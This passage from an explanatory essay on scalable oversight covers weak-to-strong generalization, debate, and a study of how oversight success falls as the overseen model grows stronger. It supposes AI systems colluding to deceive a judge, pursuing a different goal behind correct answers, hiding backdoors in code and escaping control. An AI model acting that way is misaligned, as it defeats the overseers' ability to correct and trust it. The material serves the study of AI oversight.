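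2. Train a large model on the small model's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find the most it could achieve.

The result is the share of the performance gap recovered:

(accuracy with weak labels − small model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − small model's accuracy).

If the small model gets 60 percent right, and the large model gets 70 percent with weak labels but would have gotten 80 percent with correct ones, the large model has recovered (70 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 50 percent, of the gap.

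This is more directly relevant to competitiveness than a judge's accuracy, because the model trained on correct labels is a simple version of the unaligned benchmark. In the example, the weakly supervised model is still 10 points behind that model, though a rival can train on correct labels only where they exist.

The percentage also depends on the starting point, so the same experiment can look disappointing or successful. Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45 percent of the gap, measured from the accuracy of AI feedback. The standard test measures from the accuracy of the judge working alone, which was 66.7 percent here. By that measure, debate recovered about 76 percent of the gap and plain AI feedback recovered 56 percent.

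The main danger is that the strong model learns to copy its teacher's mistakes. The 2023 study added a term to the training objective that increases the strong model's confidence in its own predictions, which improved results on most of the datasets. This approach makes sense when the model's predictions differ from its teacher's because they are more accurate. But they might also differ because the model has learned a different goal, and extra confidence would then make that problem worse.

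A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), concludes that the weak model has to be accurate and well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. It also concludes that the strong model shouldn't be trained for too long, since it will start to fit the weak model's errors. As with AI feedback, developers without correct answers can't easily tell when to stop training.

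These results don't show whether the strong model is trying to help. Its accuracy on labelled questions measures how much ability weak supervision can bring out, but a model with other aims might give the same answers.

### When the overseer falls further behind

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes with the difference in ability. They rated models on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of 10 to 1, so the weaker player wins about 9 percent of the time. For general ability they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the answers they prefer, and they acknowledged that this is an imperfect measure. They then had models play an overseer or its opponent in four games:

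| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after two AIs argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

These figures come from fitted curves and assume that the overseers work as a chain. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next check. Shorter steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed.

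Suppose an overseer has 10 to 1 odds of beating an equally able opponent, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game. With a 400-point gap in ability, a single check succeeds 50 percent of the time. If the gap is split into two checks of 200 points, each succeeds 76 percent of the time, and both succeed 58 percent of the time. Splitting it into three lowers the overall success rate to 56 percent. With an 800-point gap, the best chain has four checks and succeeds only 33 percent of the time.

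Engels and colleagues found the same pattern in their games, where success rates fell further as the overseen model got stronger. Even the best figure in the table is far below the standards for other dangerous technologies. For example, Engels and colleagues note that US rules require aircraft to have a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per hour.

Debate did best partly because more capable judges made better decisions, while more capable debaters weren't harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the attacker more than the inspector. Stronger attackers were better at writing a backdoor that worked, but no better at hiding one. This suggests that researchers can design some forms of oversight to favour the overseer.

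The games are still very different from real oversight. The judge in the debate game could rely on the two AIs to oppose each other, whereas advanced AIs might cooperate to deceive it. An AI may also be much better or worse at a real escape than at role-playing one. The models tested were much less capable than those of late 2026, so the curves may not fit newer models.

The study doesn't measure what oversight costs a developer or how capable the overseen model becomes, so it provides little evidence about competitiveness. But its chains take time. At each extra step, people must train and check another model before the next step can begin, while a rival that skips the checks can go straight to the strongest model it can build.
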